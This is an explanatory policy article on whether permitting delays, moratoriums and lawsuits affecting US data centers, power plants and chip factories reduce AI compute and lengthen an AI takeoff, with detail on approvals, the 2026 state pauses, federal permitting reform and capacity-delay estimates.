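# Does slow permitting of data centers, power plants and chip factories slow an AI takeoff, and does the delay make it safer?

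## What is the argument that slow permitting buys time?

Current AI runs on specialised chips, which AI companies install by the tens of thousands in data centers, large buildings that also hold cooling and electrical equipment. Adding computing capacity means building more data centers, along with the power plants and lines that supply them and the factories that make the chips. Nearly all of this construction needs approval from a zoning board, an environmental agency or a utility regulator, and occasionally from a court or voters. Approval is often delayed and sometimes never granted.

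Some people who worry about where AI is heading think slow permitting has an unintended benefit. If data centers, power plants and chip factories are built later, they reason, very capable AI may arrive more gradually, giving researchers and governments more time to prepare. Others with much the same worries think the delay does little to reduce the danger, and some think it makes matters worse. The disagreement began to matter in practice in 2026. On November 3, voters favored limits on data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*). The resistance crosses party lines, and in August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered regulators to freeze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finishes an audit (Truth on the Market, 2026, *The Data Center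 Chessboard Has No Pause Button*).

### Takeoff, compute and algorithmic progress

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly matching human experts to far exceeding them. A takeoff is fast or slow depending on how long this period lasts, not when it begins. The main reason to expect a fast one is that AI systems can do AI research, so each generation helps build the next. Advocates of slowing down care a good deal about how long takeoff lasts. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen, presenting a plan for an internationally agreed slowdown, said he wanted development to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

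*Compute* is the computing capacity available for AI. People measure it in chips, in the electric power the chips draw (megawatts or gigawatts, the units used in permits), or in FLOP, meaning arithmetic operations. An AI company uses compute in three ways. Training compute produces a final model, in a very long run during which the system adjusts billions of internal numbers until it performs well. Experiment compute tests research ideas, mostly in smaller trial runs that never become products. Inference compute runs finished models for users, such as when a chatbot answers a question or an AI agent works on code. A company that is short of compute can move chips from one use to another, within limits. Which use it cuts strongly affects whether the shortage holds back the best models or only makes existing ones slower and more expensive to use.

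Capability also grows without new chips. *Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods, such as a better model design or better training data, that gets more capability from the same compute. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's training compute doubles every year and better methods also double what each chip accomplishes. The company's effective capacity then quadruples every year. If construction stopped completely and the number of chips stayed fixed, capacity would still double every year. But that growth might slow too, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which use compute. Much of the dispute is about how strongly algorithmic progress depends on having more compute.

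### The five links

The argument that slow permitting buys time is a chain:

1. Law delays construction.
2. Delayed construction means less compute than there would otherwise have been.
3. Less compute means slower growth in capability.
4. Slower growth in capability means a longer takeoff.
5. A longer takeoff is safer.

Nat Purser, a policy advocate at Public Knowledge, summarizes the argument in Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* in order to attack it. She is criticizing a deliberate halt, the federal moratorium that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed in 2026, which she calls a "double-bank shot": "regulating buildings, in order to constrain compute, in order to pause capabilities." An accidental delay would have to work through the same steps without anyone directing it toward that goal.

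Few people dispute that permitting laws delay construction. It is less clear whether the delay leaves the world with less compute, because a developer turned away by one county may build in the next one or in another country. Compute improves AI capability by allowing bigger training runs and more experiments, and better methods can make up for some of the loss of either. Slower growth in capability lengthens a takeoff only if the slowdown happens during it. A permit fight that ends before AI reaches expert level may delay the start of the takeoff without changing its length.

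A longer takeoff is thought to be safer because "safety progress takes time," as *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, puts it. Alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually intend, proceeds in rounds: researchers test a system, fix what is wrong and test again. If a much stronger system arrives before they have finished with the present one, they have time for few rounds. Laws and treaties take time as well. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point about feedback forcefully and puts almost all of the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI in fast takeoffs. The essay still opposes pausing, for reasons discussed below.

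A year's delay at a building site may shrink at each link in the chain until it slows takeoff by a few days or less, but that is still more than zero. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2022) described a tendency among people who think about AI risk to treat any delay that cannot last forever as worthless. She called this a bad mental habit, though she allowed that the diagnosis might be unfair, and replied that real effects are usually finite. So it matters how much delay remains at the end of the chain, and what is lost by delaying.

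### Legal friction and other brakes

*Legal friction* is delay or cancellation of construction caused by permits, zoning, reviews, lawsuits, moratoriums (temporary legal halts on accepting or approving projects) or regulators' approvals, where the people responsible acted for reasons other than slowing AI. Economists use "friction" more broadly. In *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums*, Schrager applies it to anything that may slow, divert or stop economic activity, which would include a strike or a copper shortage.

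The narrower sense is useful because so many other things delay the same projects. The Week's *Data centers* (2026), a digest of press reports from October, lists worker shortages, a lack of gas turbines, grid constraints, permitting delays and community opposition. Permitting delays are legal friction, and opposition becomes legal friction once it leads to a lawsuit, a lost vote or a refused permit. Shortages of workers, turbines and chips are ordinary scarcity. Finance is a separate constraint, since first-time developers are behind almost half of the American data center pipeline and some of them may fail to build what they have promised, regardless of zoning decisions. Grid limits are a mixed case, because interconnection, the process by which a large power user or power plant joins the grid, combines regulatory approval with engineering work and scarce equipment.

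These delays do not simply add up, because a data center cannot open until all its requirements are met. The last one to arrive, the *binding constraint*, sets the finishing date. If a site's turbines will not come until 2029, a permit that slips from 2027 to 2028 does not delay any compute. At other sites, the law clearly does delay projects. Oracle issued a force majeure notice, a step companies normally reserve for events such as natural disasters, over its Project Jupiter in New Mexico after state regulators blocked a gas pipeline meant to serve the site.

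The delay is unplanned, because the voters and officials who cause it are mostly concerned with things other than AI safety. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused environmental permits for the largest new data centers in July 2026 in response to concerns about energy demand, water, air quality and noise, according to ECOS's *New York governor issues first statewide moratorium on large scale data centers*. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reported that voters deciding on ballot measures in November had much the same worries, and were also concerned about the size of the sites. Purser says that land use and electricity drove Denver's moratorium, and that hailing it as a win for AI safety reads a motive into it afterwards. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, calls the typical objection "prosaic rather than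 cinematic" but suspects that vaguer fears about jobs and runaway machines may lie beneath it.

The motive for a delay also affects which projects it slows and for how long. Under Larsen's plan, companies in several countries would scale up slowly together, with verification. When legal disputes cause the delay, nobody chooses how long it lasts or which projects it affects. It ends when the dispute over a site ends, and it may hold up a building meant for ordinary cloud services while a training campus two states away opens on schedule.

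### Three answers

People who welcome the delay accept all five links, at least in part. They borrow most of their serious arguments from the case for slowing AI on purpose. Grace, whose essay is the usual starting point, counted reducing the compute available for AI among the ways to slow it down, and argued that obstacles hold back technology more easily than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. If a technology that valuable could sit idle for a decade with nobody trying to stop it, then reviews and lawsuits might slow AI too. A more political argument is that even a short delay is worth having if it pushes a decision past an election. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI*, a 2026 post on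 the forum LessWrong that otherwise opposes the moratorium, concedes that a halt of six to twelve months might be just enough to leave the most important decisions to a more competent administration.

Others argue that the delay would do little to slow the development of dangerous AI. Andy Masley, a writer who has spent much of his time rebutting claims about data centers' environmental harm but also takes the risks of advanced AI seriously, makes this case tentatively. He thinks developers mostly respond to local opposition by building elsewhere, so the country's total compute hardly falls. He adds that frontier training, where most dangerous capabilities first appear, takes place at perhaps a dozen campuses that local opposition has so far not affected. Restrictions on new buildings would then limit inference, making AI slower, more expensive and harder for the public to get while the models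 kept improving. Others stress that existing chips are enough to keep research going. The LessWrong post points out that data centers already in operation would run throughout a moratorium, and that companies would spend the money they saved on buildings on better research with the compute they have. The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software at an accelerating rate without more chips. People who make these arguments doubt that delayed construction means less compute and, above all, that less compute means slower growth in capability. They are not all allies of the industry. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour call for an outright prohibition on superintelligence but reject data center bans because dangerous AI could still be built under them.

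Others think the delay does harm, and they dispute the last two links. *AI pause will likely backfire* accepts that the danger of AI comes from sudden jumps in capability, but concludes that a pause is probably bad because it makes such jumps more likely. The usual explanation is a *compute overhang*, unused room for a fast jump in capability once a limit on compute or training goes away. Chips and better methods accumulate while construction waits, and when the buildings open, several years of growth arrive at once. Purser expects construction to move to jurisdictions with weaker rules, so that governments lose the leverage they have over buildings on their own soil. She also asks what anybody intends to do with the time gained. In *The problem with pausing data centers*, Koopman and Frazier write that constraining compute "doesn't buy time for safety" and only "rations progress through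 politics."

These last two answers often appear together, but they are not always consistent. Koopman and Frazier insist that pausing data centers is pausing AI, which Masley denies. Masley can consistently hold that the backlash is both ineffective and somewhat harmful, because the harms he describes are political and don't require a slowdown. Voters may credit a politician for banning buildings and then see no need for a law about the models. An overhang, however, does require a slowdown. If permits barely affect the frontier, little unused room can build up, so anyone who fears a sudden jump when the permits come through is assuming that the buildings make a difference.

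## Which laws and permits can hold up AI infrastructure?

A large data center in the United States needs approval from a local government, a state environmental agency, and an electric utility together with the commission that regulates it. Some also need a federal agency's approval. Suppose a company wants to build a 300-megawatt campus, which would draw about as much power as a quarter of a million American homes, on private farmland. It can seek most of the approvals at the same time, so the delay depends more on the slowest one than on how many there are.

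### From farmland to a working data center

The developer usually begins by buying an option on the land, a right to purchase it later at an agreed price, so that it doesn't have to buy the land if the county rejects the project. Developers have often asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements at this stage. *Data Center Opponents Won’t Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law* (Liu, Thornton and Stock, 2026) reports that the secrecy has lost developers support and that Amazon has stopped circulating such agreements.

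Agricultural land needs rezoning, a vote by the county board to change what the owner may build there. Many counties also require a special-use permit, with conditions on noise, building height or distance from the nearest houses. These approvals take several months if nobody objects but can take two years if residents organize, and a court can still void the approval afterward. In December 2023 the supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia, approved the Digital Gateway, a plan for 37 data centers on about 2,100 acres. In August 2025 a judge voided the rezoning because the county had not advertised the public hearing properly. Developers don't need a vote where the zoning code already allows data centers "by right," but counties that want more control have been removing that permission. Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centers, did so in March 2025.

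The state environmental agency, or a county health department acting for it, has to approve anything on the site that burns fuel. Nearly every large data center has diesel generators for power cuts, and a growing number have gas turbines that run all the time. Backup generators usually qualify for a minor air permit, which takes a few months. Turbines for a whole campus may emit enough to count as a major source of pollution, in which case the developer has to model the effect on local air and install the best available controls. The Clean Air Act gives the agency a year to decide on a major permit once the application is complete. Neighbors can comment on a draft permit and appeal the final one.

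Some companies have looked for ways around the air permit. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, ran gas turbines at its Memphis data center for about a year before the county health department issued a permit for them in July 2025. The company argued that temporary turbines did not need one. Liu and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency issued guidance that exempts "islanded" plants, which power a data center without connecting to the grid, from limits on certain pollutants that cause acid rain. Air permits will matter to more projects than they used to, because developers are planning many gas plants at data center sites. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that completing all of these plants would raise emissions from American power generation by about 10% over 2025 levels.

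If the campus buys its electricity, the local utility must have enough to sell. In most states a public utility commission must approve new power plants, and often also special rates or contracts for very large customers. Consumer advocates, environmental groups and other big users of power can argue against the utility at the commission's hearings. Approval can take months even when the commission is willing. For Meta's data center in northeast Louisiana, the utility, Entergy, asked in late October 2024 for permission to build three gas plants and received it in August 2025. Opponents can still go to court after approval. Tony Mendoza, a Sierra Club attorney who is challenging gas plants meant for the site, told Liu and colleagues that the fight relies heavily on state laws.

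Interconnection is often the longest step. Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator study whether existing lines and substations can carry the new load, then list the upgrades it would need. Dominion Energy, which supplies most of northern Virginia's data centers, told developers in 2024 that sites needing more than 100 megawatts might wait up to seven years. Much of such a wait is engineering and construction, though any new line also needs its own approvals. Neighbors have little say over the studies, but a governor can interfere with the process, as Abbott did in Texas.

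A developer can shorten the wait by generating its own power, but it then needs a larger air permit and usually a gas pipeline. State regulators blocked the pipeline for Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. Mariel Nanasi, who heads New Energy Economy, a nonprofit fighting Oracle's plans there, told Liu and colleagues, "We still have the power to block many destructive projects."

Most data centers never go through federal environmental review. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their own decisions. It does not apply to a private company that builds on private land with private money, however large the building. A review starts when the company needs something from a federal agency, such as a right-of-way across public land, a grant, or a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers to fill a wetland.

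The amount of paperwork depends on the expected harm, as the Congressional Research Service's *H.R. 4776, Standardizing Permitting and Expediting Economic Development Act (SPEED Act)* explains. If the agency expects significant effects, it writes an environmental impact statement, which compares the project with alternatives. If it expects no significant effects, or does not know, it writes a shorter environmental assessment. It doesn't have to write either if the project fits a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally do little damage. Since 2023, federal law has set deadlines of two years for a statement and one year for an assessment. A developer who can choose among farmland sites can often avoid both documents by staying out of wetlands, or by filling so little that the project qualifies for one of the Army Corps of Engineers' nationwide permits, which cover routine small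 jobs.

### Power plants, transmission lines and chip factories

A new gas plant or solar farm needs local zoning approval or a state siting certificate, an air permit if it burns fuel, and approval to connect to the grid as a supplier. For many projects, the grid connection takes longest. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that the typical project completed in 2023 began operating nearly five years after its connection request.

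A gas plant also needs fuel, and an interstate pipeline requires approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and a certificate from each state on its route that it will not harm water quality. New York refused the Constitution pipeline a certificate in 2016. States will find it harder to refuse in future, because the EPA released a rule on December 2, 2026 that sharply curtails their oversight of energy projects under the Clean Water Act, according to *Trump signs permitting bill into law* (Portuondo, 2026).

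Lawsuits can add years to any of these processes. *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*, a comparison of three reform bills, puts the average delay from litigation at nearly four years. That figure is a poor guide to the delay for a typical plant, because the paper argues for reform and the average presumably leaves out projects that nobody took to court.

Transmission lines face worse delays, because a long line crosses many jurisdictions and any of them may hold it up. The SunZia line, which carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona and California, went through nearly two decades of permitting and legal challenges (St. John, 2026, *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill*). SunZia is an extreme case. The Business Council for Sustainable Energy (BCSE), a trade group, gives an average of ten years for "transmission interconnection," which could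 mean building a line or connecting a plant to one.

Chip factories need zoning, air and wastewater permits, and very large supplies of water and power. They became subject to federal review mainly through federal funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered subsidies for building factories in the United States, and because awarding a subsidy is a federal action, NEPA applied to plants it might not otherwise have covered. Congress largely reversed this with the Building Chips in America Act, signed in October 2024. It exempts a subsidized factory from NEPA review if construction began by the end of 2024, if the aid is only a loan or loan guarantee, or if the aid covers no more than a tenth of the cost.

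An exemption from one law left the others in place. Micron, whose memory chips include the kind used beside AI processors, announced in October 2022 that it would spend up to $100 billion on a factory complex in Clay, New York, near Syracuse. The site contained wetlands, so Micron needed a permit from the Army Corps. New York also has its own environmental review law, which applies to state and local approvals whether or not a project receives federal money. The agencies finished their review in November 2025, and Micron broke ground in January 2026, more than three years after the announcement. Some of that gap was probably commercial, since memory makers time their factories to demand. Permits for American factories have so far had little effect on the supply of AI processors, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan.

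### New York, Texas and the local moratoriums

All of the approvals above existed before the backlash against data centers, but in 2026 officials began to withhold them from data centers as a class. Lawmakers in 15 states introduced moratorium bills. Only the bills in Maine and New York reached a governor, and neither governor signed, according to *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a one-year pause, but Governor Hochul imposed a moratorium on her own instead, according to *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* (Hughes, 2026).

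New York Governor Hochul's executive order of July 14 pauses state environmental permits for up to one year for new hyperscale data centers, the very large kind that cloud and AI companies use. *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, WebWire's copy of the governor's press release, describes the pause as time to write rules that protect electricity customers and the environment. The threshold is "at least" 50 megawatts in Coen's *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) and "exceeding" 50 in The Real Deal's *Hochul orders 1-year ban on large data center construction* (2026). The order applies to projects that had not yet received permits to start.

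By pausing environmental permits, the governor can stop a large project without overruling any town's zoning board, because a site with dozens of diesel generators needs state approval. The pause does not stop a 40-megawatt data center, or a much larger one that already had its permits. As signed, it must end by July 14, 2027.

The Texas order works through the grid and is less definite about how long it will last. On August 3, Governor Abbott told the state's Public Utility Commission and ERCOT, the operator of the main Texas grid, to audit every data center in ERCOT's interconnection queue, and he halted approvals until they finish. It was unclear how long the audit would take. Developers have to disclose their tax breaks, power and water use, ownership, and efforts to limit the effects on nearby communities. Projects that fail the audit can't connect to the grid. Abbott said he ordered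 the audit because some data centers had not answered the commission's survey about water and power (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

ERCOT was tracking more than 1,800 projects in its queue, which together had requested over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the new requests for power were for data centers. Most of these projects are not expected to be built, since developers file requests for several sites and build on one. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reports that about 300 large data centers could face delays and that the directive leaves out many other projects.

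An order that works through ERCOT's queue cannot reach every data center in Texas. ERCOT's grid does not cover El Paso, much of the Panhandle or parts of east Texas, and Meta is building a campus in El Paso that it plans to expand to a gigawatt. A site that makes all its own power does not need to join the queue either. Texas has since elected a Democratic governor, one of at least nine new governors who, according to Liu and colleagues, campaigned on pausing or restricting data centers. The state is therefore unlikely to loosen its approach when the governor changes in January.

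Ireland tried something similar several years earlier. Data centers there used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, mostly around Dublin. In late 2021 the energy regulator told the grid operator, EirGrid, to consider local grid limits before connecting more of them. EirGrid in effect stopped offering new connections in the Dublin area and expected the pause to last until 2028. In December 2025 the regulator replaced the pause with a rule requiring large new data centers to provide generation or storage to match their demand. Ireland has one regulator and one grid operator, so a single decision closed the country's main market for about four years. In the US, a developer turned away by Texas can try the other 49 states, most of which leave the decision to their counties.

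Those counties are becoming less welcoming. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause new data centers. Officials mostly intended to pause only while they wrote development standards. In October, *California cities pull the plug on data centers* (CalMatters, 2026) counted at least 26 resolutions, moratoriums or bans that local governments in the state had passed or proposed since June. According to Aton, the burden on companies outlasts any one pause, because they now have to deal with hundreds of local governments, each with its own rules, which adds time and expense even to projects that are eventually approved.

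The details vary a good deal, as Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, shows:

- Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 on November 9 to extend its moratorium to June 30, 2027. Until then the city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data center.
- Memphis, where xAI has its main training site, rejected an 18-month pause on a 6–6 tie, then passed one of 135 days by 7–5 on October 20.
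- Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August. In November its council was still arguing over the permanent rules and sent some of them back to the planning commission.
- Boise, Idaho, approved an immediate moratorium on "mega data centers" on November 10, though the city had no applications for any.

The Boise vote is a reason not to treat the number of moratoriums as the number of delayed buildings. A pause in a city that no developer has approached delays nothing, at least for now. Short pauses may also cause little delay, because a developer can spend four months on grid studies and land surveys while it waits for the council. But councils tend to extend pauses while the rules are unfinished, and a pause can become permanent.

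Voters have gone further than councils. Greenwood, drawing on the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia, reports at least 50 local measures on data centers in 13 states during 2026. Voters had decided 47 of them by November 4, and 46 went in favor of tighter control, including 40 of the 41 on the November 3 ballot. Some of the 46 were rejections of proposals to encourage development, not new restrictions. But at least 17 of the measures that passed in November were complete bans, according to Liu and colleagues, and several places will hold special elections on similar restrictions through early 2027.

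In polling by the energy news site Heatmap, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42% a year earlier (*What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers*, 2026). A county supervisor who votes to approve one now takes a political risk that hardly existed in 2024.

### The federal response

The federal government has been trying to speed up permitting, but its power to do so is limited. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), an executive order President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the lines, plants and chip factories that serve them. It directs agencies to look for categorical exclusions that would spare these projects a full review, offers sites on federal land, and directs the EPA to speed up its permits. It also directs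 agencies to presume that federal aid covering less than half of a project's cost does not trigger NEPA. These measures remove only federal obstacles, because a president has no authority over county zoning boards.

Congress went further with the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026 (BAAJA), or H.R. 2347, which the Senate passed 62–33 on November 19 and the House passed 249–176 on December 1. It became law on December 3, 2026, according to The White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026). The bill was originally about the taxation of damages paid to victims of sexual abuse. Its sponsors substituted the permitting text but kept the tax provision at the end, as the substitute version, the U.S. Senate's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), shows.

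The largest changes concern lawsuits over federal environmental reviews. Opponents used to have six years to sue, and a court that found a flaw could cancel the approval and freeze construction while the agency started again. Opponents now have 150 days, the court can only send the review back for correction, and only people who commented during the public comment period may sue, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). The comment requirement may matter as much as the deadline, because residents who first hear of a project when construction starts will be unable to sue.

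The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill that could make it harder to stop* (2026) describes how environmental groups used NEPA to hold up the Northern Corridor Highway across public land in southern Utah. Under the new law, courts will no longer be able to halt a project on that ground. The Supreme Court had already told judges to defer heavily to agencies on environmental reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025).

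Most of these changes take time to have an effect. Section 1103 of the bill as introduced gave every agency 180 days after enactment to rewrite its NEPA procedures, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026). That matches the June 1, 2027 deadline that Joule Post reports.

The law both helps and burdens data centers. Earthjustice, an environmental litigation group, warned that it would fast-track their construction, while some supporters insisted that it would not help them at all. Heatmap rejects both descriptions. A data center that is on public land or has to fill a wetland should get federal approval sooner, and the Army Corps's nationwide permits now last ten years instead of five. But ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) explains that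 data centers have to pay for their own grid connections instead of passing the cost to households. Energy Secretary Chris Wright has said they must also develop their own power supply and put up capital in advance. These requirements could slow a developer with little money. They might also make some utility commissions more willing to approve large customers, since higher bills are among the most common complaints.

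The law does much more for transmission lines. Since 2005, FERC has had some power to approve lines that states have not approved, but court decisions in favor of states, landowners and environmental groups made that power nearly useless. Under BAAJA, a developer can go to FERC if the state has neither approved nor denied the line after a year, according to St. John. In the bill that the sponsors introduced on September 30, the test was whether a permit is in the public interest, according to *Senate permitting bill would expand federal role in transmission siting* (DiGangi, 2026).

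The law also exempts reconductoring, which is stringing better cables along an existing route where agencies have already studied the land, from NEPA review. A 2024 report by the University of California, Berkeley, and the think tank GridLab, which St. John cites, estimated that widespread reconductoring could quadruple how fast the grid adds capacity by 2035. Other sections cover regional planning and who pays for new lines. Geman (2026), in *President Trump signs landmark infrastructure permitting bill*, expects lobbying over how agencies carry them out.

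The difference comes from who must approve the projects. A long transmission line often crosses federal land and more than one state, so it needs federal permits anyway, and Congress has clear authority over interstate power. The great majority of data centers are on private land and need approval from state and local authorities rather than federal agencies, as Liu and colleagues point out. The law takes some powers away from states, including part of their ability to challenge projects over water quality and to delay certain interstate lines, but it doesn't change zoning or utility commissions' authority over what a data center's supplier may build. It offers local governments technical help in assessing proposals but doesn't make them approve any.

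Some opponents think the law could intensify the backlash. The economist Jacob Hochard told Liu and colleagues that he expects developers to respond to what he calls an "effective social veto" with larger concessions, such as paved roads, a new school or improvements to a local hospital. BAAJA may bring the opening date forward, perhaps by years, where a county has already agreed and the developer is waiting for a power line. But Congress did not override the need for local consent, so a developer that a county has refused must persuade it or find another county.

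## How much computing capacity does legal friction remove?

News reports about stalled data centers tend to mix up three quantities. *Announced* capacity is what developers say they will build. *Delayed or cancelled* capacity is the part of those plans that has missed its date or been dropped. *Lost* capacity is computing power that would be running by a given date if no permit, vote or lawsuit had delayed or blocked it, and that isn't running elsewhere. Only lost capacity can slow AI, and nobody measures it directly because it depends on what would have happened otherwise.

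Companies have announced far more data center capacity than they are likely to build. By June 2026 American utilities had pending requests from large new customers for more than a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of power, according to Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Data centers in operation that spring totaled about 37 gigawatts, according to *Vulcan Monthly Update*, a newsletter from SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite.

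Part of the gap comes from duplicate applications, like those in the Texas grid queue. Latitude Media reports that these make it hard for analysts to tell how much will come online. A developer that wants one building may apply in five counties and be refused in two. A reporter could then accurately count two blocked projects, even though the developer still built the one it wanted.

Opening dates are not much more reliable. SynMax suspects companies of using 2027 dates as "strategic placeholders" that make them look like leaders in AI without committing them to anything soon. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite Data City, a planned 5-gigawatt campus whose developer promised 300 megawatts in 2026. Satellite images show no work on the site. A forecaster who believed the announcement would now record 300 megawatts of delay, though there is no sign that permitting caused it.

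### When a permit delay costs nothing

Suppose a developer applies for a permit that takes 12 months and, on the same day, orders a transformer that takes 36. The site cannot open until the transformer arrives, so the opening date would be the same if the permit took 24 months or were abolished. In this case, the permit delay does not reduce computing capacity.

If the developer instead waits for the permit before ordering the transformer, the two waits add up to 48 months, and the permit delays the project by a full year. A developer with little money may have no choice, since manufacturers want payment early. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems now typically pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. The big cloud companies order transformers and switchgear well before construction and keep several sites in reserve. The same county process can therefore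 delay an inexperienced developer by a year without delaying Microsoft.

Waits for equipment and grid connections are long enough to make the example realistic. Large transformers take more than two years on average to arrive in North America, and sometimes five, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. SemiAnalysis estimates that grid connections take seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas. According to 404 Media's *Data Centers Are Easy to Build*, a company can get a new AI data center running in a year, but the new energy infrastructure to power it could take a decade.

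Blame for delays is hard to divide for the same reason. If the permit and the transformer both take 36 months, speeding up only one saves no time, and there is no good answer to which one caused the delay. Most published counts assign each project one cause or none.

### Projects behind schedule

The claim that half of the data centers due in 2026 would be late comes from Sightline Climate, a firm that sells data on energy infrastructure. It tracks 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts announced since 2024, and checks their promised opening dates against construction, grid connections and permits. Sightline Climate (2026) concluded that 30–50% of the world's capacity due in 2026 was unlikely to open that year. At least 16 gigawatts were due. About five were under construction in February, while up to 11 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits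 delays*. Sightline's range is lower than the share with no sign of construction, so it already allows for some builders making up lost time.

Sightline had found only nine cancellations. More than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 ran late before most of the moratoriums existed, so many projects run late even without them. Sightline attributes the missing gigawatts to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

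Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April for an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical equipment, a supply problem rather than a legal one. Within days, other outlets turned the figure into "half of data centers canceled." Knuhtsen and colleagues object that Sightline mostly sees large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to fall behind schedule. Sightline counted about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, but SemiAnalysis's satellite images showed more than that at the sites of the two biggest cloud companies alone. SemiAnalysis's forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% in six months for data centers that cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for those they rent.

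SemiAnalysis sells a rival forecast, but its point about speculative projects is hard to dismiss. Its own forecast may still be too high. SynMax's *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers*, published in July, forecasts 14–16 gigawatts of new US data center capacity in 2026, compared with SemiAnalysis's 21. SynMax dates a project from when satellite images first show land being cleared. About 2 of the 21 gigawatts had no cleared land by July, and several more would have had to finish faster than similar projects usually do.

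The gap for 2027 is wider. The research firm IIR Energy, SynMax's partner, expected roughly 37 gigawatts to open in the United States that year. About 20 of them had not begun land clearing on August 4, 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying*. The median project takes about 18 months from clearing to completion, so a site that started the next day would open around February 2028. SynMax expects completions in 2027 in the low 20s of gigawatts. Ten days after the August 4 count, SynMax's *Placing the Bust* put the uncleared share at 39%, or about 14 gigawatts. Builders are unlikely to have cleared land for 6 gigawatts in ten days, so the two figures probably use different counting rules. Either way, more than a third of the capacity promised for 2027 was very likely to be late.

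SynMax thinks projects are held up before construction, because those already under way are keeping to schedule. SynMax's *The Megawatt Is the Bottleneck* reports that the company has never seen a developer cancel a project after clearing the land. Permits could explain this, since zoning and air permits come before land clearing, but power contracts and financing also come first and could explain it equally well. According to Business Report, access to electricity is the biggest obstacle, with about 600 gigawatts of proposed projects still looking for power and only 183 gigawatts covered by signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. SynMax also counts 189.6 gigawatts as held up by "construction friction." This is five times the capacity it found operating in the spring, so most of it must be proposals that were years from opening.

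### Projects that opponents stopped

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* report lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first quarter, roughly as much as in all of 2025. In the second quarter, opposition blocked or delayed 45 projects worth $68 billion, more than half of the large projects the group had begun tracking in that period, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

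These totals are a better guide to political trouble than to lost compute. The group's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covered projects that ran into permitting or regulatory challenges, most of them backed by organized activists. Projects were listed because they faced opposition, so a project's inclusion does not show that opposition determined when it was finished. A six-month delay also adds as many dollars to the total as a permanent refusal of the same project.

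Relae, another firm that tracks the disputes, counts only projects that stopped, so its count comes closest to isolating the effect of the law. It found 16 in the third quarter of 2026, worth an estimated $64 billion, against seven in the same quarter of 2025. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports that local governments formally denied seven of the 16 and stopped four more with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. A legal decision therefore ended at least 11. The withdrawals are ambiguous because, as Knuhtsen and colleagues say, developers increasingly pull out before a vote so that opponents elsewhere cannot cite a rejection. Cloud companies also abandon other sites without any announcement. *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (Johnson, 2026) gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must be an error for $271 billion.

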